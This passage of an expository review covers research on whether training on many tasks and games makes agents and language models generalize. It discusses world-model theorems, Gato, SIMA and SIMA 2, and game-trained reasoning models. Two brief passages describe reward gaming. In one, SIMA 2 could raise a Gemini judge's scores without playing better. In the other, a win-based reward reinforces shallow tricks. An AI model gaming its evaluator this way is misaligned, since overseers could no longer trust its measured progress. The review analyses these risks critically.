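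*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also finds this change consistently across several settings, including a task about balls and urns. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a mathematical model by Lu and colleagues in which the change is sharp, and reports that the change persists when the training tasks have more structure. But *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (June 2026) noted that there was still no clear theoretical account of when and how diversity helps. It analyzes a single-layer network that does linear regression, and cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which networks learned faster when they trained on several kinds of function together than on each kind alone.

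### What a competent agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent, however it was trained, must contain a world model if it is competent at a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals. A world model here is an estimate of how likely each outcome is after each action. Such an agent would have more than a list of skills, because it could in principle use the same model to plan for any other goal in that environment.

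The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in.
- The probability of each outcome depends only on the current state and the action, and never changes.
- The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.
- The agent receives its goal as an input and never chooses at random.
- For every goal with up to n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An agent with δ = 0 is perfect, and one with δ = 0.4 achieves at least 60% of the best possible success rate.

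A goal is a series of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such series. The choices reveal how the model works.

Take a robot that stands beside a cube and gets hold of it in 70% of its attempts. A tester wants to find out this number by watching the robot's decisions, without looking inside its network. The tester sets a goal that the robot can achieve in either of two ways:

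- turn left first, then make ten attempts, of which at most k succeed;
- turn right first, then make ten attempts, of which more than k succeed.

After each success, the robot puts the cube back and tries again. It cannot influence the result by fumbling on purpose, because every attempt is the same action with the same chance of success. It chooses only which way to turn, and a perfect robot turns towards the more likely option.

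The tester repeats the question with increasing values of k. At k = 6, the chance of at most six successes is 35% and the chance of more than six is 65%, so the robot turns right. At k = 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, so it turns left. Richens and colleagues' procedure takes the value at which the agent switches, subtracts 0.5 and divides by the number of attempts, which gives 6.5 ÷ 10 = 0.65. With 100 attempts, the robot switches at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. The tester recovers the whole model by doing this for every combination of state, action and outcome.

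An imperfect robot gives a less precise estimate. With δ = 0.4, it may choose the worse option as long as that option's chance is at least 60% of the better one's. At k = 7, the two chances are 38% and 62%. Since 60% of 62% is about 37%, the robot may turn either way. It therefore switches at k = 7 or k = 8, and the estimate is 0.65 or 0.75.

In general, if p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

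|p̂ − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

A goal with ten attempts has depth n = 21, because each attempt involves two sub-goals (making the attempt and getting the required result) and the opening turn adds one more. The imperfect robot's error is then at most √(0.42 ÷ 12) ≈ 0.19. With 100 attempts, the depth is 201 and the limit falls to about 0.06. Halving this limit requires competence at goals about four times as long. Even an agent that fails often must contain an accurate model if it meets the standard for long enough goals.

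The agent doesn't need to know much about rare events. Suppose the cube breaks in one attempt out of 1,000. Over 100 attempts, "no breakages" is by far the most likely result, and a perfect robot would bet on it for any breakage rate up to about 0.7%. The agent's choices therefore can't show whether it knows that the cube ever breaks.

### Why one-step goals are different

An agent whose goals all end after one action can act optimally without a world model. Suppose the robot can grab the cube or scoop it up, and its goal is to be holding the cube after one move. It only has to know which action is more likely to work. It would choose grabbing if grabbing worked 90% of the time and scooping 80%, and also if the chances were 2% and 1%, so we could learn almost nothing about either number from its choice.

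Richens and colleagues prove this with an environment in which every action has the same effect. All choices are then equally good, whatever the probabilities are. The same perfect one-step policy therefore fits every possible value of a given probability, and no procedure can use the policy to narrow that value down. Longer goals avoid this problem because they let the tester compare the chance of an outcome with a fixed number, such as seven in ten, instead of with the unknown chance of another action.

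This affects which games could teach an agent how its world works. If each decision in a game needs only a ranking of the immediate options, an agent can master the game by learning that ranking. Under the theorem, the agent's success doesn't prove that it has a world model, though it may have one.

### How much the theorem proves

The theorem as first stated covers agents that never choose at random and can see their whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, though the choices of a randomising agent reveal less. Suppose δ = 0.4 and the agent faces two exclusive options whose chances of success add up to 100%. An agent that never randomises has to pick the better option once its chance exceeds 62.5%, while a randomising agent has to pick it more than half the time only once its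 chance exceeds about 83%. In the example with ten attempts, the randomising agent's switch could come anywhere from k = 6 to k = 8. Longer goals still make the estimate as accurate as one likes, provided that δ is below one half. Cifuentes also shows that the agent has to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on agents trained for between 500 and 10,000 steps in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. For the agents with the most training, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 600. For those with the least, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, since deeper goals cannot reveal knowledge that an agent lacks. The procedure worked even though every agent failed some goals completely, which violates an assumption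 of the theorem. However, the researchers had built these agents to learn a model and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model an agent already has, but not that varied training produces one in an agent without a built-in planner.

The theorem has the same gap. It shows that an agent already competent at many goals has a model, but not that practice at many goals will make an agent competent at others, which is the claim supporters of open-ended play need.

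An agent can also "contain" a model in the theorem's sense without using it to plan. A huge table that listed the right action for every goal and every situation would satisfy the theorem. A tester could recover the probabilities from its entries, but looking up an action would involve no calculation with them. Richens and colleagues say that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. If an agent has to fit its knowledge into a limited network, a compact model is a more plausible explanation of such broad competence than a table, but that argument rests on what networks can store and is not part of the proof.

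### Beyond the family of tasks

Goddard and colleagues cite regression experiments by Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, in which transformers trained on a variety of tasks largely failed to learn a new kind of function linking inputs to targets from examples. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz kept the functions the same but changed the range of inputs, and the networks failed there too. Goddard and colleagues think more varied training inputs might have prevented this second failure, and their own trials gave some support, though the results were noisy. Ridge regression is a general method for linear problems, but learning it does not teach a network to recognize when a problem is not linear.

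A world model has a similar limit. Richens and colleagues argue that achieving goals in a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one. Suppose a lamp beside a door lights up whenever the door unlocks. To achieve any goal in that building, an agent only has to know what follows from each of its actions, not whether the lock controls the lamp or the lamp's circuit controls the lock. If an electrician then disconnects the lamp, the agent has to know which controls which to predict whether the door will still open. The probabilities it learned fit both arrangements, so even a perfect model of the old building may not be enough to predict this.

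An agent trained in XLand is in the same position. It may learn a method for any game made of XLand's relations and objects, or even a model of XLand's physics, but it still would not know how another world works. Learning a card game after training on physical tasks, as at level four, would be a far larger change than disconnecting a lamp, and none of these experiments attempted anything comparable.

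It is also hard to tell whether XLand's agents passed such a threshold. In regression, the threshold depended on how many independent numbers distinguish one task from another, and nobody can count these for XLand's games. Raventós and colleagues raise the same problem for language, where it is unclear how to divide text into tasks.

The theorem also doesn't apply directly to those agents, because neither version of XLand's goal language can express a goal such as "succeed in more than seven of ten attempts". Richens and colleagues believe that other sets of simple tasks would also work, and suggest that identifying them could help train general agents. Designers of game generators could then choose games based on what an agent has to know to win them, instead of relying on the number of games.

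## Gato, SIMA and SIMA 2: one network for many commercial games

XLand's games all use the same body, set of objects and form of goal. Commercial video games have much less in common, because different studios made them to be distinct. If a single network trains on many of them, practice at one game may improve its play in another (positive transfer), make no difference, or worsen it (negative transfer), for instance because the games compete for the same weights. The DeepMind agents Gato, SIMA and SIMA 2 provide evidence on which of these happens.

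### Gato: 604 tasks in one network

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained one Transformer, Gato, on data from 604 tasks. With the same weights, it could play Atari games, stack blocks with a real robot arm, caption images and hold a simple conversation. The researchers converted words, image patches, button presses and the forces on a robot's joints into tokens, the numbered units in which language models handle text. They put these tokens in one long sequence, and the network learned to predict the next piece of text or the next action.

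Gato learned its games by imitating recordings of specialist agents' better rounds, not by playing. Those agents had mastered the simulated tasks through reinforcement learning. Because Gato's set of tasks was fixed, it tests the effect of training on many tasks but not the effect of open-ended play.

Gato matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on 51 Atari games did so in 44. This looks like negative transfer, and Reed and colleagues, who had limited Gato's size so that it could control a robot in real time, suspected that it was too small for so many tasks. *RoboCat* (2023), on a later agent for robot arms, also found that a network needs enough capacity to learn many tasks together, at least if the tasks are hard. But Atari made up only about a fifth of Gato's training data, so the all-Atari network may have had more practice at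 the games. Because that network also learned dozens of games at once, the comparison tests the effect of adding robots, text and pictures to Atari and doesn't show whether Atari games help one another.

A second experiment tested transfer to new tasks. The researchers removed all data for four tasks, trained several versions of a smaller Gato on different parts of the remaining data, and fine-tuned each version on a limited number of demonstrations of the missing task. The table compares these versions with a network that had no earlier training.

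| Held-out task | After training on everything | After training on the same family of tasks | After training on text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Best result | Second best | No benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | Best result, by a smaller margin | Second best | Worse than no earlier training |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | No better than the same family alone | Close to the maximum score | Some benefit |
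| Atari boxing | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |

In boxing, the network without earlier training seemed to do best. Reed and colleagues suggested that boxing's images look too different from the other data. If so, they must also look too different from the other Atari games, because training on those alone didn't help either.

Transfer was much stronger when the new task closely resembled an old one. Gato's training data included a robot arm stacking red blocks on blue ones, and the researchers trained it further on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, along with some simulated demonstrations. It then succeeded in 60% of its attempts, compared with 0.5% for a network trained only on demonstrations of the new task.

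### SIMA: does practice at other games help?

Google DeepMind (2024) presented SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) as a shift from individual games to an agent that follows instructions in many. As *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) explains, SIMA sees the same screen as a human player, receives a written instruction such as "go to the spaceship", and responds with keyboard presses and mouse movements. It has no access to the game's internal data. Its games included No Man's Sky, in which players explore planets, the Viking survival game Valheim, and Goat Simulator 3, in which the player is a destructive goat. The researchers also used several simpler worlds built for research.

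SIMA learned by imitating people. In some recordings, one person gave instructions and another carried them out, so the words always came before the actions. Most of the tasks, such as turning left, picking raspberries or opening a menu, take less than about ten seconds.

The researchers compared three kinds of agent:

- The main agent trained on all the environments except two commercial games.
- Each specialist trained on a single environment.
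- Each left-out agent trained like the main agent, but without the environment used to test it.

The main agent and the specialists all had the same pretrained components for processing images and video, so the comparison isolates the effect of the gameplay data. On average, the main agent did 67% better than the specialists. If a specialist completed 30 tasks out of 100, an improvement of that size would mean completing 50. The improvement was statistically significant in all seven environments tested, which is clear evidence of positive transfer.

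The size of the gain is less certain. The researchers trained each specialist only once, and a specialist that sees the same recordings too often may start to memorise them. In Goat Simulator 3, where they had little data, they guarded against this by using the version of the specialist from its best stage of training. In the other environments, the main agent may have done better partly because it had too much varied data to memorise.

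The left-out agents did surprisingly well. In Goat Simulator 3, an agent that had never trained on the game performed about as well as the specialist, although the specialist was easier to match because there was little data to train it on. Specialists were generally better at interactions peculiar to their game, while left-out agents were better at common skills such as walking down a hill. Left-out agents could also pick up an object by its colour, because colours are the same across games and the left mouse button grabs objects in most of them. This is zero-shot success at level three of the four-level scale, but mostly limited to what games have in common.

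SIMA may have benefited from joint training, while Gato's Atari play did not, because SIMA's games have so much in common. All are three-dimensional, with the same controls and many of the same activities. SIMA was still far from expert. On a set of tasks in No Man's Sky, it succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 60% for experienced players and 11% for a version of SIMA that received no instructions.

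### SIMA 2: a language model learns to play

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) rebuilds the agent around Gemini, Google's family of language models, which can also interpret images. The agent has to react quickly, so it uses Gemini Flash-Lite, a less capable model than Gemini Pro. The model receives video frames and an instruction, then writes text that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. It can also write out its reasoning and talk to the user.

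Most of the game data again came from recordings of people playing, this time in seven commercial games and three research environments. The recordings contained actions but no reasoning, so the researchers used Gemini Pro to add suitable thoughts and dialogue to a small set of good examples. They also mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary training data to preserve its other abilities. After this imitation stage, they trained the agent with reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check.

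According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025), SIMA 2 completed 65% of the test tasks, compared with 31% for the first SIMA and 71% for people. The human players knew the games, but some tasks had time limits as short as three seconds, and people did better without the limits. SIMA 2 came close to the human players at interacting with things and handling objects, but was weaker at gathering resources and fighting. To hunt a deer in Valheim, for instance, a player has to creep up from downwind and strike quickly, then chase the deer if it runs.

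These results come from games in the training data. The team also tested SIMA 2 on two games it had not trained on. One was ASKA, a Viking game about building a village, and the other was Minecraft, where the test covered 50 types of task. SIMA 2 beat the first SIMA by more than 10 percentage points in each game. In Minecraft, it completed tasks of 26 types, whereas the first SIMA could only dig up dirt and fight spiders.

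People who had never played these games succeeded on about 32% of sampled ASKA tasks and 19% of sampled Minecraft tasks. The SIMA Team concluded that SIMA 2 was approaching the level of a first-time player. But the team counted only people's first attempts, because players learned the mechanics and layout within two or three tasks and were then no longer beginners. The comparison therefore excludes the rapid learning that Chollet's definition of intelligence emphasises.

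In less formal tests, SIMA 2 followed people's instructions to play the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, an adventure game in which the player sucks up slime with a handheld device. No training game had such a device, but the words "absorb" and "hold" appeared on the screen, and SIMA 2 worked out that it should hold down the mouse button. It could also find its way to landmarks in photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, a DeepMind model that creates a scene from a text description and updates it as the player moves.

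### Practice without human players

In its first form, SIMA 2 learned from a fixed set of recordings and tasks. The team then built a loop in which the agent could go on learning in a new game without further human demonstrations:

1. A Gemini model looks at the current scene and sets a task that the agent can probably do.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives the attempt a score from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. It also considers whether the agent wasted effort.
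4. The agent trains on its scored attempts, and the task setter uses the results to focus on weak skills.

This training is much closer to open-ended play than imitation is. It resembles XLand's curriculum, except that a language model selects the tasks instead of a filter or a measure of regret. Because training changes its weights, SIMA 2 keeps what it learns, whereas AdA lost what it had learned when its memory was wiped.

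To test the learning separately from the choice of tasks, the team first used a fixed list of tasks in ASKA. SIMA 2 initially passed fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training it passed them all, and its average score exceeded that of people with hours of experience in the game. However, these scores came from the same model whose scores the agent had been trained to raise. An agent can learn to score higher with such a model without getting better at the game. People may also lose points for wandering about, even when they complete a task.

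A second test is more convincing because it doesn't depend on those scores. After practising tasks that Gemini set, the agent played ASKA from the start, following human instructions. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. It had also learned to use the crafting menu, which differs from those in the training games and had given it trouble at first.

The SIMA Team ran the same loop in Genie 3. The agent practised tasks in city scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and then attempted tasks in natural landscapes, such as walking to a red mushroom. Its scores rose on most of the landscape tasks too. These tasks mainly involved navigation, and the team called the result preliminary.

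Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), called the agent "a significant step in the direction of Artificial General Intelligence" but also listed its weaknesses. SIMA 2 struggles with very long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and checking whether it has reached its goal. It remembers only a short stretch of play, since a longer memory would slow its reactions. Precise control and reliable understanding of complex 3D scenes also remain unsolved. The team could partly make up for the short memory by having Gemini Pro give the instructions and keep a written summary of events.

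Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result, according to NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. He said earlier attempts to train one system on multiple games had not succeeded, and he described playing in real time from the screen alone as "hard mode". He and his colleagues have since argued that language models almost always fail at games they have not seen, according to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*.

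### Play or pretraining?

SIMA 2's success in new games is hard to attribute to its training on games, because Gemini had already learned about the world from text and images before it controlled a character. Some of SIMA 2's abilities clearly came from Gemini. It follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although its game data was all in English, and it understands that a picture of an axe followed by one of a tree means "chop down a tree".

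Other cases are less clear. Google DeepMind highlighted SIMA 2's ability to apply its understanding of "mining" in one game to "harvesting" in another, and compared this with the broad generalization of human thought. But the ordinary text Gemini was trained on would have included both words and reflected their similarity. Minecraft raises the same problem on a larger scale because the internet is full of guides to it. ASKA is a better test because it came out only in 2024, but a model trained on text about campfires and axes already has a good deal of knowledge relevant to a game about a Viking village.

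Gemini's knowledge was not enough by itself. Without game training, Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the training games and Gemini Pro on 7.0%, even after the researchers had worked hard on the prompts. Game training therefore made a very large difference. It may have taught general skills that carry over to new games, or it may mainly have taught Gemini to use a keyboard and mouse to act on what it already knew. A few games, or even one, might be enough to teach that.

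The most useful ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient to measure its effect, would vary the number of training games. Researchers would fine-tune copies of the same Gemini model on one, three and ten games, keeping the total amount of play the same, and test each copy in ASKA. If scores rose with the number of games, that would show that variety matters, as it did for the small regression networks, which learned a general method when trained on more tasks. Equal scores would suggest that variety had contributed little.

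Training another agent on all ten games from random weights could show how much Gemini's pretraining contributes, but this test would be less informative because the agent might fail simply by not understanding the instructions. Testers would also need to measure how well Gemini plays ASKA without any game training. The SIMA Team reports none of these results. Its comparison with the first SIMA cannot replace them, because the network, the data and the training method all changed at once.

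The first SIMA is therefore better evidence than SIMA 2 about the effect of training on many games, although it plays much worse. The specialist agents it was compared with differed from it only in not having trained on the other games. Abi Raad and colleagues also tested the effect of pretraining by replacing the pretrained vision components with one trained from scratch. The resulting agent did worse overall, and the difference was statistically significant in four of the seven environments. Training on many games and pretraining both helped, but the pretrained components supplied far less knowledge than Gemini does, so the relative importance of the two may be different in SIMA 2.

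### DeepMind's later work with games

In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described research in EVE Online, a space game in which many players share a lasting world. The game requires planning over weeks or months, far beyond SIMA 2's short memory. General Gemini models have also been used as players. According to *Google DeepMind dévoile en aperçu de recherche Genie 4*, Gemini 3.8 Flash acts inside the worlds that Genie 4 generates, breaking goals into steps and checking whether its actions have worked.

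In October 2026, DeepMind researchers reported that four agents based on Gemini 4 Argon had finished Minecraft by defeating its final dragon. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*, the agents played for about 27 hours, wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times. They divided up the work themselves and had no tools made specially for the task. This is a far longer chain of dependent steps than anything SIMA 2 completed. But the agents acted through a standard programming library, which supplies structured information that a human player doesn't get, according to CDN's *Cuatro agentes de IA Gemini se pasan Minecraft sin ayuda humana*. The library let them write code, which they were already good at, instead of using the screen and mouse, with which the earlier Gemini models had failed. The game was on its easy setting, and the researchers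 documented only one run. Since Minecraft is so well documented, the agents' success is weak evidence about learning an unfamiliar game.

### The effect on Gemini's other abilities

Fine-tuning a language model on new material often damages its earlier abilities, so the SIMA Team tested SIMA 2 on tasks unrelated to games. It scored 8.4% lower than the original Gemini model on a coding test, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on difficult science questions. These are relative changes, so a model that had answered 60 of 100 science questions correctly would answer about 48 after a 19.5% drop.

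The team called the losses minor and argued that skill in games need not reduce general intelligence. A fall of almost a fifth in science is hard to call minor, especially as the training included ordinary Gemini data to prevent it. Still, the losses don't show that training on games is harmful in itself, because learning to produce mouse movements is an unusual task for a language model. Other researchers have trained language models on games and reported gains in mathematics.

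## Language models that reason better after playing games

Several research groups have had language models play simple games by writing out their reasoning, then tested the models on mathematics, science and programming. These experiments are the most direct evidence yet on far transfer, because a game like Snake shares no rules, goals or controls with an exam.

In these experiments, the model reads a description of a game, writes its reasoning and ends with a move. A program scores the result, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce high-scoring text, including the reasoning before the move. The model also writes out its reasoning before answering exam questions, so reasoning habits that win games could help it answer those questions too.

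The tests involve a change of domain, as at level four of the four-level scale. But they measure how well the model answers immediately after playing, not how quickly it learns the new subject. These models had also been trained on a great deal of mathematics before they played any games, so the games might teach them something new or just help them make better use of what they had already learned.

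### Snake and rotated objects

In *Play to Generalize* (2025), Xie, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two games, using a method they call ViGaL (Visual Game Learning). The model, part of Alibaba's Qwen family, has 7 billion weights and can interpret images as well as text. The paper later appeared at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

In the first game, Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a ten-by-ten board. The model sees a position and names the best move, which brings its snake closer to an apple without killing it, and the worst, which loses the game. In the second, Rotation, it sees two pictures of an object and decides whether the object has turned 90° or 180° between them. A correct answer earns 1 point and correct formatting earns 0.1. The team produced 36,000 examples for each game. A separate program played the Snake games, and the model judged individual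 positions from them rather than playing whole games itself.

The researchers then had the model play seven Atari games it had not trained on, for 1,000 steps each. Its total score was 2,251, compared with 1,253 before training. Ms. Pac-Man accounts for 700 of the extra 998 points, and points are not comparable between games. The model improved in five games, stayed the same in Pong and got worse in Breakout, which is more informative than the total.

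The results on reasoning tests, as percentages of correct answers, were:

| Test | Before training | After Snake | After Rotation | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with pictures | 47.7 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 50.6 |
| Geometry | 44.8 | 55.0 | 57.9 | 57.1 |
| Arithmetic about scenes of blocks | 54.9 | 82.6 | 80.7 | 81.7 |
| College subjects | 45.7 | 46.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 |

By far the largest gain is on the block scenes. Six other models that started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained on ordinary reasoning data also improved on that test, to 65–83%, so the gain is not specific to games. The gains in mathematics and college subjects are two or three points.

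Xie and colleagues emphasise that their model beat MM-Eureka, a version of the same model trained on mathematics, by 28.7 points in geometry. But MM-Eureka scored only 3.8% on one of the two geometry tests, where the original model scored 45.6%. Such a large drop may reflect a problem with how MM-Eureka gave its answers rather than weak geometry skills. In mathematics, Xie and colleagues' model beat MM-Eureka by half a point.

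The Snake prompts included reasoning advice written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, such as finding the nearest apple by calculating Manhattan distances (counting steps along rows and columns). Without this advice, Snake training raised the mathematics score by only 0.3 points, from 47.7 to 48.0, and the geometry score by about half as much as with it. The model saw no worked solutions or equations during training, as claimed, but some of its improvement came from mathematical hints and not from the game.

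### A model that plays against itself

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used self-play, as OpenAI had done in hide-and-seek. One model played both sides of three text games: tic-tac-toe, a negotiation over resources, and Kuhn Poker, a tiny version of poker with a three-card deck. The model received a reward only at the end of each game, +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

Because the two sides of a game may have unequal chances of winning, the algorithm keeps a running average of the reward for each side of each game and subtracts it from the result. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.3 and the second averages −0.3, a win counts as 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second, who had the harder task. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped reasoning and wrote only its moves, and its scores on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

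The researchers tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics. Average scores rose from 34.0% to 44.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base, from 39.5% to 49.6% for a version twice as large, and from 25.8% to 33.8% for Octothinker, a model from the Llama family. All three are base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained to follow instructions. Models with more training improved much less. An instruction-tuned Llama gained 2.0 points, and a DeepSeek model that had already trained on reasoning gained 1.4.

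To find out what carried over, the team had GPT-4.1 label the kinds of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. For example, a poker player who holds the jack, the lowest card, and faces a bet should fold, because calling loses two chips and folding loses only one. Working this out requires listing the cases and calculating what each is worth. Late in training, GPT-4.1 found case-by-case analysis in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. It found calculations of expected value in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, as one would expect if most exam questions do not involve chance. The same methods appeared in both places, but this does not show that the model learned them from the games, since case-by-case analysis is also common in its mathematics training data.

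### Winning for the wrong reasons

A reward for winning cannot distinguish good reasoning from a trick that happens to work. *STRATAGEM* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares a player who bets because a king beats a queen with one who lists the possible hands and calculates the expected value of each choice. If both win, SPIRAL reinforces their reasoning equally, although only the second player's would help in an exam. The paper also points out that a game's rules and setting stay fixed, so a player can repeat the same shallow routine every turn, whereas each step in a mathematical proof changes what remains to be done.

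Their method therefore has GPT-4 read a sample of the games and score the reasoning. The learning signal for a game becomes

A′ = A × φ + 0.2 × ψ,

where A is SPIRAL's signal, the result minus the running average. The first score, φ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how abstract, well structured and principled the reasoning is. The second, ψ, lies between −1 and 1 and measures whether the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays coherent from turn to turn. If A is 0.7 and both scores are 1, the signal is 0.9. If the player won through card lore and never developed the idea, both scores might be 0, and the model learns nothing from the win.

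Oddly, if A is −0.7 after a loss, the model learns to avoid the abstract reasoning it used but not a trick it used, because multiplying by φ = 0 removes penalties as well as rewards. So φ controls how much the model learns from a game, and only ψ directly rewards better reasoning.

The method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, while the researchers' own rerun of SPIRAL left it at 10%. The test had 30 questions, so the gain was from three correct answers to six. On a coding test, the starting model scored 67.9%, the rerun of SPIRAL 77.4% and the new method 77.9%, so GPT-4's scoring added almost nothing there.

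The comparison with SPIRAL also depends on which SPIRAL results are used. On the eight tests common to both papers, the new method averages 43.3% and the rerun of SPIRAL averages 37.5%, but Liu and colleagues had published an average of 44.5% for SPIRAL. Differences in computing resources or in how each team ran the tests may explain the gap between the two SPIRAL results. Until someone explains it, it is unclear whether scoring the reasoning improves on rewarding wins alone.

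Feng and colleagues have better evidence that the reasoning itself changed. Five people who did not know which model had written each answer rated its abstraction at 4.06 out of 5, compared with 3.24 for SPIRAL. However, the instructions given to GPT-4, which acted as the judge, included expected value and Bayes' theorem as examples of good reasoning, and mathematics and coding as areas where it should apply. So the model was learning both from the games and from a judge that favoured mathematical language.

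### A hundred games against a hundred problems

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, September 2026) compared training on games with training on mathematics and code. The group, led from the Mila institute in Quebec, rebuilt more than 300 games and game-like tasks as text. A grid of characters shows where everything is, a legend explains the characters, and the model replies with a named action such as "move right". The tasks include puzzles, mazes, dungeons, arcade games, survival games and the 16 Procgen games.

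They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of these tasks for 100 gradient steps (weight updates). Before each step, the model played 1,024 episodes in groups of 32, with one task per group, for a total of 102,400 episodes. The algorithm reinforced the episodes that scored above their group's average. On new instances of the same 100 tasks, the average score rose from 0.012 to 0.319 out of a maximum of 1, which is a level-one result.

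The test of transfer used Reasoning Gym, a collection of programs that generate puzzles and check the answers, which other researchers also use for training. The team took 31 kinds of puzzle, generated 100 of each and gave the model three attempts at every one, with up to about 32,000 tokens per answer. They also trained two more copies of the starting model with the same learning method, one on 100 mathematics problems and the other on 100 coding problems. Accuracy was:

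- 56.04% for the starting model
- 58.98% after training on code
- 62.29% after training on mathematics
- 63.48% after training on games.

Training on games beat training on mathematics by 1.19 percentage points, or about 111 of 9,300 attempts, with a 95% interval of 0.38 to 2.02. That interval accounts only for the choice of problems and the sampling of answers. The researchers trained each model once, and a second run might reverse their order. Mathematics training was ahead when answers were limited to 2,000 or 8,000 tokens, and the difference was inconclusive at 16,000. At the full length, the mathematics-trained model solved slightly more puzzles at least once in three attempts (74.74%, compared with 74.19%), but this difference was also inconclusive.

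The comparison also gave the games an advantage in variety. Each game task could produce new mazes or levels, whereas the mathematics run reused the same 100 questions. If that run also lasted 100 steps, the model attempted each question about 1,000 times. Its score on those questions rose quickly and then levelled off, as one might expect when it had little left to learn from them. Training on newly generated mathematics problems would have made the comparison fairer.

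The experiment shows that training on games can be about as good as training on mathematics for these puzzles, but not that it is better. Even that is surprising, since the model's training consisted of maze and dungeon games.

### How far the puzzles are from the games

Eight of the 31 kinds of puzzle are themselves games, but accuracy also rose on the other 23, from 48.52% to 58.12% at 8,000 tokens. Puzzles that aren't games can still resemble the training games, however. At 16,000 tokens, the largest gain was 14.7 points on ARC puzzles, in which the solver has to find the rule that changes one pattern of cells into another. The model had relevant practice from reading grids of characters over 100,000 training episodes. Problems about networks of connected points improved by 8.7 points and may likewise have benefited from practice at finding routes.

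The 8.2-point improvement in algebra is harder to explain this way, and it is the study's best evidence that something more general carried over.

The gains disappeared on tests less like the games. The table includes MathArena, which uses problems from recent math competitions, and two versions of SWE-bench, in which a model must fix bugs in real software.

| Test | Before | After games | Change in points (95% interval) |
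|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym, 32,000 tokens | 56.04% | 63.48% | +7.44 (6.55 to 8.34) |
| MathArena | 78.55% | 78.42% | −0.14 (−2.46 to 2.19) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 9.60% | 7.20% | −2.40 (−4.80 to 0.00) |
| SWE-bench Pro | 7.99% | 8.85% | +0.87 (−1.56 to 3.30) |

Creus Castanyer and colleagues call the changes on MathArena and SWE-bench inconclusive. The results are compatible with a two-point improvement in competition mathematics, but not a seven-point one.

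The model's whole gain on Reasoning Gym could have come from finishing more of its answers within the token limit. Before training on games, 22.55% of its answers were cut off at the limit. After training, only 6.54% were, and the average answer was about a third shorter. If every unfinished answer was wrong, the starting model was right in 72% of the answers it finished, and the game-trained model in 68%. The trained model probably finished more of the hard problems, so its lower score does not mean that it reasoned worse.

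Games could plausibly teach a model the useful skill of stopping deliberation and committing to a move. That would also fit the MathArena result, since the model had twice as many tokens there and so less need to be brief. But training on mathematics and code also reduced unfinished answers, so the researchers note that this reduction alone cannot explain the differences between the three kinds of training.

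### New ability or old ability drawn out

Finishing on time is one example of a broader explanation, that training elicits ability the model already had. Interest in this idea grew after Shao and colleagues published *Spurious Rewards* in 2025. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with rewards given at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. Its score on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo2, improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

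Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must have had the ability beforehand. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing accounts of how the training brought it out:

- Clipping. Training algorithms limit how far a single update can change the model. Under random rewards, this limit may favour whatever the model already tends to do, which for this model includes reasoning in the style of computer code.
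- Contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. It had probably seen many of them before. On a test it could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
- Model strength. The bias from clipping may be too small to matter, and strong models outside the Qwen family may gain from random rewards too.

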